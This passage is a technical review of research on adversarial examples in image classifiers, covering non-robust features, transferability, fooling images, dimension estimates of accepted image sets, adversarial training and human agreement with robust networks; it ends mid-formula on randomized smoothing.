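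Engstrom and colleagues accept the result but say they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing every accidental flaw in a network would still leave it vulnerable. They also argue that standard attacks contain more than a small amount of useful features, because their own network's predictions matched the correct labels more often than the shifted ones. In Nakkiran's replication, however, this was true only when the attack limited the perturbation's total length. When the limit applied to each pixel, the predictions matched the shifted labels more often, so which kind of feature has more influence depends on the attack.

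Nakkiran's counterexample is also a problem for the geometric explanation. Its perturbations move images across the first network's boundary just as standard ones do. If the second network could rebuild that boundary from any set of perturbed images, it should have done so here too, but it labeled only 2.5% of real images correctly. Shamir and colleagues' explanation must also assume that the second network would become steep in the directions of the perturbations by itself. Engstrom and colleagues make the same objection to Wallace, whose account doesn't distinguish Nakkiran's images from standard adversarial examples either.

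Nakkiran describes a standard perturbation as the sum of an on-manifold part, which contains features, and a random off-manifold part. The new method is meant to use only the off-manifold part. If this description is right, off-manifold perturbations carry no information about real images, but Nakkiran did not measure how far the perturbations leave the manifold. The method removes whatever the ten other networks respond to, which could include off-manifold directions that all eleven networks share.

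A second experiment shows how accidental weaknesses can arise during training. Nakkiran made pictures that were all white or all black, with slight noise in every pixel, and mislabeled 10% of them. A simple rule can classify such pictures correctly even if every pixel changes by 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. After one pass through 10,000 pictures, a network had learned a robust rule. By the time it had also fitted nearly all the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel reversed its answer on almost every test picture. To fit an isolated wrong label, a network must change its answer over a very short distance, and this made it fragile everywhere. More training reduced robustness here, whereas Haldar and colleagues found that it improved robustness on ordinary datasets.

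### Why do perturbations fool other networks?

Adversarial examples made for one network can also fool others, which suggests that the networks' weaknesses have a common source. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to non-robust features, because networks that learn from similar photographs will find similar patterns in them. To test this, they trained networks of five designs on the pictures with shifted labels, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most about real images from these pictures were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Engstrom and colleagues add that Nakkiran's perturbations fit the same trend, since they don't transfer and networks don't learn about real images from them.

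The trend shows that transfer and learning go together, but doesn't explain why. If two networks are sensitive to the same directions, a perturbation along those directions will fool both, and the second network will also learn easily from pictures perturbed that way. This holds whether the directions reflect patterns in photographs or a way of extending a rule beyond the manifold that both networks share.

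In *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), Chen and Liu develop the second possibility mathematically. They write a network's score for two classes as a product,

f(x) = b(x) · φ(x), with φ(x) = (r − d) / (r + d).

The factor b is positive near one class and negative near the other. φ depends only on d, the distance from x to the manifold the network has learned. It equals 1 on the manifold and becomes negative beyond a distance r, which reverses the network's answer. If r is 0.1 for two networks, a perturbation that moves an image 0.2 away from the manifold gives φ = −1/3 in both, so both change their answers. Chen and Liu prove that if two networks have the same φ, all of one network's adversarial examples also fool the other, at least for images in the regions where the first has learned a label. This holds even if the first network's labels are wrong, which would explain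 why inaccurate networks can produce adversarial examples that transfer.

The theorem assumes that the networks have learned the same manifold shape, so it cannot show that real networks do. The model also implies, implausibly, that random noise only slightly longer than r would fool these networks as effectively as any attack, because φ depends on distance alone. Real networks usually withstand random noise of the same length as a successful adversarial perturbation.

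*Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* claims the opposite, that the off-manifold part of a perturbation is specific to the attacked network and transfers poorly. In its experiments, keeping attacked images closer to the manifold raised a basic attack's average success against twelve other networks from 15.2% to 20.2%. But the standard version keeps images closer to the manifold by resizing them, which mainly removes fine detail. Perturbations that remain after resizing depend less on exact pixel values, which alone might help them transfer. Generative models, which approximate the manifold better, added another four or five percentage points to the full method. This agrees with the claim, but the paper doesn't test the transfer of the on-manifold and off-manifold parts separately.

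The two papers conflict only if all off-manifold directions behave alike, and a CIFAR-10 image has thousands of them. Networks could be sensitive to some of the same directions because of their training data or design, and differ on the rest because of random starting weights or other chance effects of training. Nakkiran's results suggest this, since other networks shared only some of one network's weaknesses.

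### Training on each part separately

A direct test would run the shifted-label experiment twice, once with perturbations confined to the manifold and once with perturbations perpendicular to it. If Nakkiran's description is right, a new network should learn about real images from the first set and not from the second. On the geometric reading, the network should learn almost as much from the second set as from ordinary perturbations, because nearly all of an ordinary perturbation is perpendicular to the manifold.

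It is not clear that anyone has run exactly this experiment. Shamir and colleagues made both kinds of perturbation, but used them to test trained networks, not to train new ones. *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (2022) reports adversarial training with perturbations perpendicular to the manifold, but adversarial training keeps the correct labels. It can make a network more robust, but it can't show whether a network can learn anything about the classes from the perturbations alone.

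People would have to check the labels of the on-manifold set, because a perturbation along the manifold can turn a 7 into a real 9, and then it would be no surprise if a model learned from the label "9".

For photographs, a positive result from the perpendicular set would also be ambiguous, because faint patterns like b in the calculation above could lie outside the approximated manifold. Shamir and colleagues' artificial images avoid this problem because a formula defines their manifold exactly. The sine-wave version would be the best one to test first, because attacks on those images were already much closer to perpendicular than expected by chance. However, its manifold is curved, so a direction perpendicular to it at one image could still predict the class at another. Measuring how well each perturbation's direction predicts the class among unperturbed images would show whether the new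 network had learned from such a pattern or had only reproduced the old network's boundary.

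## What do the noise images that networks accept say about their concepts?

Having a concept of a cat includes recognising what is not a cat. Someone who recognises every photograph of a cat but also sees a cat in television static does not have the ordinary concept. Likewise, a network that confidently labels static "cat" is following a different rule from the one people use. This is perhaps the best reason to count behaviour off the manifold as evidence about concepts. It holds whether or not perturbations carry information about real images, and it does not depend on static having a correct label, because people agree that static does not show a cat.

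In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) made "fooling images" with an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to images and keeps the ones that a network labels most confidently. Within 50 generations, they had images of unrecognisable static that an MNIST network labelled as each of the digits with 99.99% confidence. An ImageNet network was harder to fool with static. Its median confidence across the 1,000 classes was only 22% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes reached 99%. Images built from regular shapes raised the median to 88%, and many of them contained a hint of the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. A second network with the same design but different starting weights gave about 64% of these images the same label, so their effect was not wholly specific to the first network. Nguyen and colleagues point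 out that such an image needs only the features that distinguish a class from others, and can lack everything else that a real member of the class would have.

### How varied are the images that a network accepts?

A few odd images could be isolated flaws in an otherwise sound rule. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, published in March 2026, Alessandro Salvatore, Stanislav Fort and Surya Ganguli argue that they are typical of what networks accept. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all images x with

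p(c | x) > 0.9,

where p(c | x) is the network's confidence that x belongs to c. To sample this set, they start from random noise, with every pixel value drawn evenly between 0 and 1. They then change the image step by step, as in projected gradient descent but clipping only values that leave this range, until the confidence passes 0.9.

They then measure how many directions the samples vary in. Let λ₁ to λ_D be the variances of the samples along their D principal components. The participation ratio is

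d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²).

It equals 1 if all the variation lies in one direction and D if the samples vary equally in every direction. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18, or 2.

The table shows Salvatore and colleagues' results. CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with descriptions, scores a picture and a text by the cosine of the angle between the vectors it computes for them. For CLIP, the researchers replaced the confidence threshold with a minimum score of 0.6.

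| Network | Pixel values | Participation ratio, photographs of one class | Participation ratio, images the network accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | 10 to 11 | about 2,650 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 |
| Standard ImageNet network | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 10 | about 250 |

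A nearest-neighbour estimate showed the same contrast, with about 20 dimensions for CIFAR-10 photographs and at least 500 for the images the standard network accepts. Samples from standard networks and CLIP look like noise. CLIP's result was the same whether the text was "a photo of a bedroom" or a string of random letters.

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, whose accuracy under attack ranged from 0% to over 70%, the more robust ones had lower participation ratios. For a few classes, samples from the most robust networks began to resemble the class. One network with 71% accuracy under attack produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, from sets with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

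Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch between a network's concepts and people's exponential, because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. By their account, a network classifies exponentially many images as cats that people would reject. They argue that this also explains adversarial examples, because the set of images that a network classifies as "cat" is so large that every photograph of a dog lies close to it.

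### Does a high dimension bring the set close to every image?

To connect dimension with distance, the same paper treats the accepted set as a solid ellipsoid with d dimensions and a random centre in the D-dimensional cube of possible images. If R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii, the average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + [ max(0, √(d/6) − R) ]².

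The 1/6 is the average squared difference between two random values between 0 and 1. The ellipsoid has no extent in D − d of the directions, so moving within it can't reduce the difference there, and these directions contribute (D − d)/6. In the other d directions together, the image is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid extends a distance R towards the image.

For CIFAR-10 images, a 20-dimensional ellipsoid with a large R is at an average squared distance of about 509, almost the same as the 512 between two random images. For ellipsoids with all 3,072 dimensions and radii between 6 and 30, Salvatore and colleagues' simulation gave about 50. (The formula treats the ellipsoid as a sphere and gives only about 11.)

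Dimension has this effect only if the radii are large. A ball of radius 1 with all 3,072 dimensions is at an average squared distance of about 468, hardly closer than an unrelated image. Even a squared distance of 50 is far larger than that of an ordinary attack, since changing every value by 8 grey levels gives a squared distance of only 3. The ellipsoid therefore illustrates a tendency but does not predict adversarial examples of the usual size.

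The participation ratio does not measure volume, which also matters. A set of very thin needles, one along each of the 3,072 axes, has a participation ratio of 3,072 but almost no volume. Salvatore and colleagues write that a 3,060-dimensional set fills nearly all of image space, but this cannot be literally true for all ten classes. No image can have over 90% confidence for two classes, so the ten sets do not overlap, and each takes up at most a tenth of the space on average. A tenth would still be enormous compared with the share that photographs take up. A set that size could also lie close to nearly every image, as the small caps on Gilmer and colleagues' spheres lay close to nearly every point. Counting how many random noise images a network accepts before any search would give a direct estimate of the volume.

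### How much of the noise comes from the search?

The samples look like noise partly because they began as noise. Each value in a random starting image has a variance of 1/12, which adds up to 256 for a CIFAR-10 image. A standard network is so fragile that a very small change can put the image in almost any class. A change with a squared length of 1 is less than half a percent of the noise's total variance, so the finished sample is almost the same noise image.

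Pure noise would in fact give nearly the reported figures. For N samples of noise with D independent values, the expected participation ratio is about

D / (1 + D/N).

With a million samples, this gives 3,063 for images of CIFAR-10's size, compared with the reported 3,060. For images of ImageNet's size, it gives about 130,800, compared with the reported "over 130,000". If the search started from images of a single uniform colour, which can vary in only three ways, equally short moves would give a participation ratio close to 3, even though the network and the set of images it accepts would be the same.

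CLIP's result for random letters supports the same conclusion. No concept corresponds to those letters, yet the measurement gives the same result for them as for "bedroom", so it can hardly depend on what CLIP has learned about bedrooms. Salvatore and colleagues, who included the letters as a control, instead take the result as a sign of misalignment.

Two of the paper's appendices are relevant to this problem. In the first, the search starts from photographs of other classes and moves them towards "truck". The distances are slightly shorter than those from noise, and the two are strongly correlated across networks. This supports the claim about distance, but the appendix does not recalculate the dimension for these samples. In the second appendix, the variances along the samples' principal components cluster around 0.1 for standard networks, close to the starting noise's variance of 1/12,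 and fine and coarse detail are equally strong in these samples, as in white noise. We would expect both findings if the search had barely changed the starting images.

The link between robustness and dimension is therefore partly built in. A fragile network will have a participation ratio near the maximum whatever its concepts are like, because the search stops almost at once. The low values for robust networks, about 250 effective dimensions, are more informative. The search moved their images a squared distance of up to about 600, more than the 512 between two unrelated noise images, so the starting noise may have left little trace. A long move does not by itself reduce the dimension, so the low values are a real finding about robust networks. With a linear classifier, for example, the search would push every image in the same direction, and apart from clipping, the images would still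 vary in all the other directions.

The fixed threshold complicates the comparison, however. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about the CIFAR-10 photographs they classify correctly, so a threshold of 90% excludes many real photographs. Dividing all of a network's scores by a constant greater than 1 would lower its confidence and shrink the accepted set further, without changing any labels or making the network harder to fool. Setting the threshold at each network's usual confidence on photographs would remove this effect. CLIP has the same problem in a more extreme form. Its threshold is 0.6, but pictures of cats typically score only about 0.3 with the text "an image of a cat", and noise scores 0.25. Few ordinary photographs of cats can therefore reach the threshold.

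#### Other ways of searching

Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, measured the same kind of set, starting from a training image of another class instead of from noise. They restricted the search to d random directions and looked for the smallest d at which it could usually reach 50% confidence in the target class. Two flat spaces inside a D-dimensional space generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least D, so the researchers took D − d as the dimension of the accepted set. For a CIFAR-10 network with over 90% test accuracy, that dimension was above 3,000 for every class.

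The high measured dimension thus does not depend on noisy starting images, but it does not necessarily mean that a classifier is fragile. A linear classifier for two classes accepts everything on one side of a flat boundary, and almost any straight line through an image crosses that boundary somewhere. One random direction is therefore enough to reach the boundary, and the measured dimension is 3,071 however far the boundary is from the image.

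In these experiments, networks whose accepted sets had a higher dimension were more robust to random noise and to 15 kinds of image corruption. Random noise is a weaker test than a deliberate attack, so this trend and the one that Salvatore and colleagues found may both be right. Larger training sets raised the dimension, and training on randomly shuffled labels lowered it. A network that has memorised random labels has learned nothing about cats, so a low dimension is not a reliable sign of a more human concept.

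The search method also affects whether the samples are recognisable. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, searched for images that match a text according to CLIP. They built each image as a sum of layers, from a single block of colour up to the full 224 × 224 pixels, and adjusted all the layers at once. They also shifted the image at random and added noise at each step, so that a pattern had to work in many positions to remain in the image. With the text "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland", the method produced recognisable volcanoes with plumes of smoke and a balance of coarse and fine detail close to that of natural photographs. Adjusting the pixels directly produced noise-like patterns instead.

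CLIP therefore responds strongly to recognisable volcanoes as well as to noise, and which one a researcher finds depends on how they search. Fort and Whitaker conclude that networks like CLIP contain much more knowledge of what things look like than their adversarial examples suggest. The noise images are still errors, but they are a poor sample of what CLIP associates with a volcano.

### Photographs are only part of the human concept

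Salvatore and colleagues compare everything the search finds with photographs alone, but the human concept of a cat also covers drawings of cats, cats in odd colours and photographs with visible grain. People give an image the same label after random noise of about 20 grey levels is added, whatever the noise's direction. They therefore still see a cat throughout a small region around a clear photograph of one. This region has as many dimensions as there are pixel values, so strictly speaking the set of images that people see as cats has the full dimension too.

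The participation ratio is less sensitive to faint noise, but heavier noise raises it. For example, if a photograph of a cat fills one quarter of an ImageNet-sized picture and static fills the rest, people would still see a cat. If the photographs alone have a participation ratio of 20, and their pixel values have a standard deviation of a quarter of the brightness range, the ratio for the pictures with static is about 500.

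Another way to make the comparison equal is to collect only the photographs that the network confidently labels "cat". For an accurate network, nearly all of these would show cats, and their participation ratio would be about 10, like that of the photographs people choose.

Neither correction removes the difference between people and networks. A ratio of 500 is still far below 130,000, and no one classifies pure static as a cat. But a handful of the sampled images is enough to show this difference, and the dimension estimates add little. Measuring how much larger the network's set is would require showing people and networks the same images, including noisy pictures and drawings, and counting how many each accepts.

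### Can a classifier answer "none of these"?

A CIFAR-10 network has ten possible labels and no option for "none of these." Its confidence in "cat" is its estimate of the probability that an image shows a cat, assuming the image belongs to one of the ten classes. Static belongs to none of them, so the network's confidence may reveal nothing about what it would count as a cat. Nguyen and colleagues give a similar explanation for their fooling images, which is that classifiers learn the probability of a label given an image, but not the probability of the image itself.

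This objection has some force, but a network can indicate uncertainty by giving each of ten classes 10%, and Salvatore and colleagues count an image only if the confidence exceeds 90%. CLIP does not have to choose, because it scores each pair of picture and text separately. It could give static a low score for every text, but the search found noise that scores about twice as high with its text as photographs of cats usually do with theirs.

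A partial remedy is to reject an input if the network's highest confidence is below a threshold, a common method described in *Classification with Reject Option* (2025). The paper distinguishes ambiguous inputs, which could belong to several classes, from novel ones, which have little or no training data near them. The threshold can catch an ambiguous input if the network divides its confidence between the classes. It cannot catch novel inputs, such as static, when the network is confident about them.

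Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this overconfidence is typical of ReLU networks, a very common kind. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and is linear within each. An input multiplied by ever larger numbers eventually stays in one region. The class scores then grow at constant but different rates, so the gap between the highest score and the rest grows without limit, and the confidence approaches 100%. A rejection rule based on the network's output can't detect this. However, pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to images.

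#### Training with a class for fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues added their fooling images to the MNIST training set as an eleventh class, retrained the network and evolved new fooling images against it. After 15 rounds of this, the new class made up a quarter of the training images, but they could still evolve unrecognisable images that the network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence.

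On ImageNet, a single round of retraining with an extra class for fooling images reduced the network's median confidence in such images from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the network had partly learned to recognise the program that drew the images. It also put in the new class 45 of 70 pictures that people had bred with the same kind of program to look like real things. A network can therefore reject fooling images because of their style, rather than because the object is missing.

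#### Modelling what each class looks like

*Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) proposes that when a search starts from noise, a robust network should either remain unsure or become confident only once the noise resembles a real example. The recognisable horse and deer from the most robust CIFAR-10 networks meet the second condition.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, built a classifier that meets it in the first way, with a separate generative model for each digit. To classify an image, it searches each model's codes for the best match and compares the ten results. A small constant in the final formula makes all ten digits equally probable when none fits. The team then ran much the same test as Salvatore and colleagues, starting from noise and searching for images that a classifier would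 label with at least 90% confidence. A standard network and an adversarially trained one both gave that much confidence to unrecognisable images, but the generative classifier did not.

Schott and colleagues also gave ordinary networks the same final formula, but the networks handled unrecognisable images no better than before. This is the best evidence that forced choice is not the whole explanation. The formula can express "none of these" only if every score is low when an image fits no class, and an ordinary network's scores do not measure fit. To improve, the networks also needed a model of what each digit looks like. The experiment covers only handwritten digits, which are much easier to model than photographs.

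#### Training networks to be unsure

Ordinary networks can also be trained to give low confidence on noise. Hein and colleagues used noise for half of the images in each training step, and trained the network to give every class equal confidence on them. The network still gave high confidence to some images close to the noise. They then changed each noise image by up to 0.3 per pixel to find the version that got the highest confidence, and trained on that version, as in adversarial training. The second method greatly reduced confidence on noise and on unrelated kinds of pictures, while the error on ordinary test images stayed about the same.

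Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, later built a classifier whose confidence is provably low far from the training data. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) describes networks whose confidence has a proven upper limit for every image within a small distance of an unfamiliar one. These networks lose almost no accuracy on CIFAR-10.

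Detectors added to a network after training are much weaker. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) tested several against projected gradient descent. On a standard ImageNet network, four scored between 0.1 and 0.2 on a scale where guessing gives 50 and perfect detection gives 100. They almost always gave attacked pictures more normal scores than ordinary ones, probably because the attack had made the network unusually confident.

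A network that classifies static as a cat lacks part of the concept, namely that static is not a cat. Training with noise can supply that part while leaving accuracy on photographs almost unchanged, so the error is weak evidence about how the network distinguishes cats from dogs.

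## Does robustness off the manifold bring concepts closer to human ones?

Adversarial training changes which features of a photograph a network responds to, and people find the new features easier to recognise. But it can also make a network keep the same prediction when an image is changed from one class to another. These effects suggest that errors off the manifold are related to a network's concepts, since removing unrelated errors would leave the concepts unchanged. Training a network to give low-confidence predictions on static, by contrast, changes its concepts very little.

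### Gradients that people can recognise

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, displayed the gradient of the loss as a picture, with one value per pixel. For ordinary networks the picture looked like noise, but for adversarially trained ones it traced edges and other visible parts of the object. They then attacked the networks with much larger perturbations than they had used in training (on CIFAR-10, a length of 4.7 instead of 0.314). Against a robust network, the attack often produced something that looked like a member of another class, whereas against an ordinary network it produced a noisy version of the original picture.

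Tsipras and colleagues explain that people ignore small pixel changes, so a network that learns to ignore them too should rely on features closer to the ones people use. They judged their images by eye and called the experiments exploratory, but later work with participants supports this idea. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), people choosing among twelve classes were better at naming images designed to excite a robust network than images designed to excite an ordinary one. Some methods now depend on this property. For example, *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses robust networks to keep gradual changes to an image meaningful.

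Robustness can also change a network's answers on unperturbed images, because a robust network may have to ignore patterns that are predictive but fragile. In Tsipras and colleagues' mathematical example, where the only robust feature matches the label 95% of the time, any classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data is at most 19% accurate under attack.

### Why robust gradients follow the manifold

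Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain the recognisable gradients by comparing a network's sensitivity on and off the manifold. Let g be the gradient of the network's output at an image, and split it into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it, g_off. If we add very faint random noise u to the image, the output changes by about g·u. For noise of variance σ² in every direction, the average square of this change is σ²|g|². If we keep only the off-manifold part of the noise, it is σ²|g_off|². Dividing the second by the first gives

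(average squared change from off-manifold noise) / (average squared change from all noise) = |g_off|² / |g|².

A network's output therefore barely changes under off-manifold noise exactly when its gradient lies almost along the manifold. The theorem holds only as the noise shrinks to zero, because a longer step perpendicular to a curved manifold can land near another part of it.

#### The gradient of an ideal classifier

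A Bayes-optimal classifier knows the true probability of every class. Srinivas and colleagues argue that its gradient lies along the manifold too. If the classes are equally common, the gradient for class y is

∇ log p(y | x) = ∇ log p(x | y) − Σⱼ p(j | x) · ∇ log p(x | j).

Each term on the right contains a direction in which the image becomes more typical of some class. On the manifold, these directions and their weighted difference are tangent to it. Adding noise to the data defines the probabilities off the manifold, but it also gives each term a pull back towards the manifold. If all classes share one manifold, this pull is about the same in every term and cancels in the weighted difference.

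The cancellation fails when the classes lie on separate manifolds. In Gilmer and colleagues' dataset of two concentric spheres, a point's class depends only on its distance from the centre, so the ideal classifier's gradient points straight outward, perpendicular to the data. A gradient along the manifold is therefore a sign of a good classifier only if the classes blend into each other, as handwritten digits do.

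Srinivas and colleagues add that an ideal classifier ignores parts of the image unrelated to the class, such as a background equally common behind cats and dogs. They call the remaining, informative variations the signal manifold, and suggest that people find gradients meaningful exactly when the gradients lie on it. To test this, they placed a letter A above or below each MNIST digit. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network.

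#### Three levels of robustness

Robust training does not distinguish between directions on and off the manifold, but it can still affect them differently. Srinivas and colleagues consider a penalty on the squared gradient norm |g|², the sum of an on-manifold and an off-manifold part. The network needs some on-manifold gradient to tell the classes apart, so reducing that part makes the labels harder to fit. Reducing the off-manifold part does not make them harder to fit, so training reduces it first.

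They tested this on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of robust training at increasing strengths, and repeated each setting from ten random starts. An autoencoder with a code of 128 numbers supplied the tangent directions. They then measured how much the network's output changed under random perturbations of a fixed size, on and off the manifold. The results fell into three regimes:

- **Weak robustness:** The network is accurate but more sensitive off the manifold than on it.
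- **Bayes-aligned robustness:** Off-manifold sensitivity has fallen below on-manifold sensitivity, which has hardly changed, and accuracy is still high.
- **Excessive robustness:** On-manifold sensitivity falls too, and accuracy drops steeply.

The gradients looked most natural in the middle regime. The researchers used an automatic measure of visual similarity to compare each gradient with the direction in which a diffusion model would change the image to make it more probable. On ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, the similarity also rose with robustness and then fell.

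The experiment supports a weaker conclusion than the theorem might suggest. The manifold has only 128 of the 3,072 dimensions, so a gradient with no preferred direction produces equal sensitivity on and off the manifold in this test, even though 96% of its squared length is off the manifold. For half of the gradient's squared length to lie along the manifold, the network would have to be about 4.8 times as sensitive on the manifold as off it. A network can therefore enter the middle regime while its gradient is still mostly off-manifold. The diffusion model is also an imperfect standard because it responds to the background, which an ideal classifier would ignore.

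Since on-manifold sensitivity stays about the same at first, robust training may mostly remove noise from the gradient and leave the network's rule for natural images largely intact. Shamir and colleagues' on-manifold attack is consistent with this, since it turned a 7 into a 9 even against an ordinary network. But almost any step along the manifold looks like a natural change, so a recognisable gradient does not show that a network's boundary between classes is where people would put it.

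### Ignoring changes that matter

A network can also fail by keeping its answer when it should change it. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, searched for small changes to MNIST digits that make people see a different digit. For each digit, they shifted, rotated, sheared and resized training images of other classes to find the closest match, then altered the digit to resemble it. One version of the attack changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average, while the other could change any pixel by up to 0.3.

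Forty people labelled the results. The paper reports that the first attack changed the human label in 55% of cases and the second in 21%. These figures probably count every image whose most common label changed. When the team required 70% of viewers to agree on the new label, they counted 48 images out of 100 for the first attack and 14 for the second.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) extended the study with a budget of 0.4 in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. The table shows how often each classifier gave the new human label to images that people now put in a different class.

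| Attack | Ordinary network | Network trained against changes of 0.3 | Schott and colleagues' generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few pixels | 80% | 56% | 58% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel | 33% | 0% | 14% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel | 51% | 16% | 18% |

Both robust classifiers did worse than the ordinary network in every row, including the generative one that had not classified noise as digits. The middle row is based on only about 21 images, and in the 2019 paper a different ordinary network also scored 0% on them. Stronger evidence comes from a series of networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained against increasingly large perturbations. The larger the perturbations, the less often the network's labels for the changed digits matched people's.

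A network with a mathematical guarantee of robustness can still give the wrong answer. One network was proven to keep the original label on 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On 100 digits from the automated attack, its answer matched the original label 96% of the time but the human label only 63% of the time. On 50 digits that a researcher had altered by hand, it matched the human label 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but it assumes that changes of this size never alter the correct label.

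Such networks can still score well on MNIST because the dataset contains robust features that people don't use. One example, from Tramèr and colleagues, is the number of pixels brighter than mid-grey. This count helps to identify an 8, and a change of 0.4 in pixel brightness rarely affects it because most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Nobody would define an 8 by its number of bright pixels, so a robust rule can be as unlike a human concept as a fragile one.

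#### One radius for two kinds of change

A pixel budget limits the size of a change but not its direction. On CIFAR-10, changing every value by 8 grey levels gives a perturbation of length 1.74. If the manifold has 128 dimensions, a random perturbation of that length moves the image only about 0.35 along it. An attacker can use the same budget to move much further along the manifold, where the true class can change. A budget small enough to prevent class changes everywhere also excludes larger perturbations that people would ignore, while a larger budget requires the network to ignore some real changes of class.

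In one of Tramèr and colleagues' ImageNet examples, a perturbation of length 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length leaves the bird clearly visible. A better measure of distance would distinguish the two changes, but they prove that finding one is as hard as the original classification task. If a measure always put two images of the same class closer together than two images of different classes, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every image correctly, by choosing the class of the nearest example.

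The mixing of directions should matter more as networks improve. Once a network stops responding to off-manifold changes, a successful attack has to use on-manifold ones, and some of those will change the class for people too.

### What people see in successful attacks

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a CIFAR-10 network that was 93.68% accurate on clean images and 73.71% accurate under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with a budget of 8 grey levels. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reported that it still ranked first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, the main public ranking. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4 grey levels, the robust networks in *VanillaBench* (2026) are 26% to 64% accurate under attack and 50% to 84% accurate on clean images, where ordinary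 networks of the same design do substantially better.

Three members of Bartoldson's team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the team's network. The team counted an image as valid if one person confidently chose the original label or if two of the four raters chose it. The other 727 images were invalid, and for 39% of these, most of the human raters gave the same label as the network. So in about 11% of successful attacks, the benchmark counted the network's answer as an error even though most of the human raters agreed with it.

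The other 1,902 images, or 72%, were still recognisable by this fairly lenient test. So most successful attacks on the best CIFAR-10 network still cause genuine errors. Excluding the invalid images raises its accuracy under attack only from 73.71% to 79.49%.

The team also estimated that people would score 90.46% on the whole attacked test set, assuming that they would correctly label every image the network got right. The team expects larger networks and more data to stop helping at a similar level, about 90%. Reaching human performance by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. The two figures may agree by coincidence, because the human estimate depends on attacks against one particular network. The raters also mislabeled some clean versions of the images, and their scores on those suggest that about a third of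 their errors on attacked images would have happened without an attack.

Other human tests are smaller. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes an audience that consistently chose the model's label over the original one, but it saw only two attacked images and had a limited choice of classes. Six people in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) stayed above 93% accuracy when the attack used geometric masks. Whether the same images fool people and networks depends on the attack.

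#### Where robust networks disagree

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared networks with people on images far from any training photograph. Using four of the most robust ImageNet networks, they searched a generative model's codes for images that two of the networks classified differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a container ship. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each of 1,008 images.

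On images that targeted them, the four networks agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice at least 85% of the time. When two networks disagree about a choice between two labels, exactly one of them matches the person, so the average across the four networks had to be 50%, however human their concepts were. But a network with a nearly human rule would have scored well above the others, and none of the four did.

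The fairer test used 17 other robust networks that had played no part in making the images. On average, they agreed with an individual participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The networks agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, so they don't share a single alternative to the human concept. The more robust of the 17 were not noticeably closer to people, but this is weak evidence of no relationship, since all 17 were among the most robust networks available.

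Reznik and colleagues didn't test ordinary networks, so their study can't show whether robust training had brought the networks closer to people. An earlier study they cite, by Tal Golan and colleagues, suggests that it does. When a robust network and an ordinary one classified an MNIST or CIFAR-10 image differently, people tended to agree with the robust network. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* also found that robust networks accept a less varied set of images. Robustness seems to bring networks part of the way towards human concepts, mainly by removing errors on images close to photographs. Adversarial training doesn't directly teach networks how to classify images further from photographs, even when people label those images consistently.

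### Training and certifying along the manifold

If a pixel budget mixes two kinds of change, one response is to define robustness along the manifold instead. Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, adapt a technique called randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If the noise has size σ and at least a share p of all possible noisy copies would get that answer, the answer provably stays the same within a distance of

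σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

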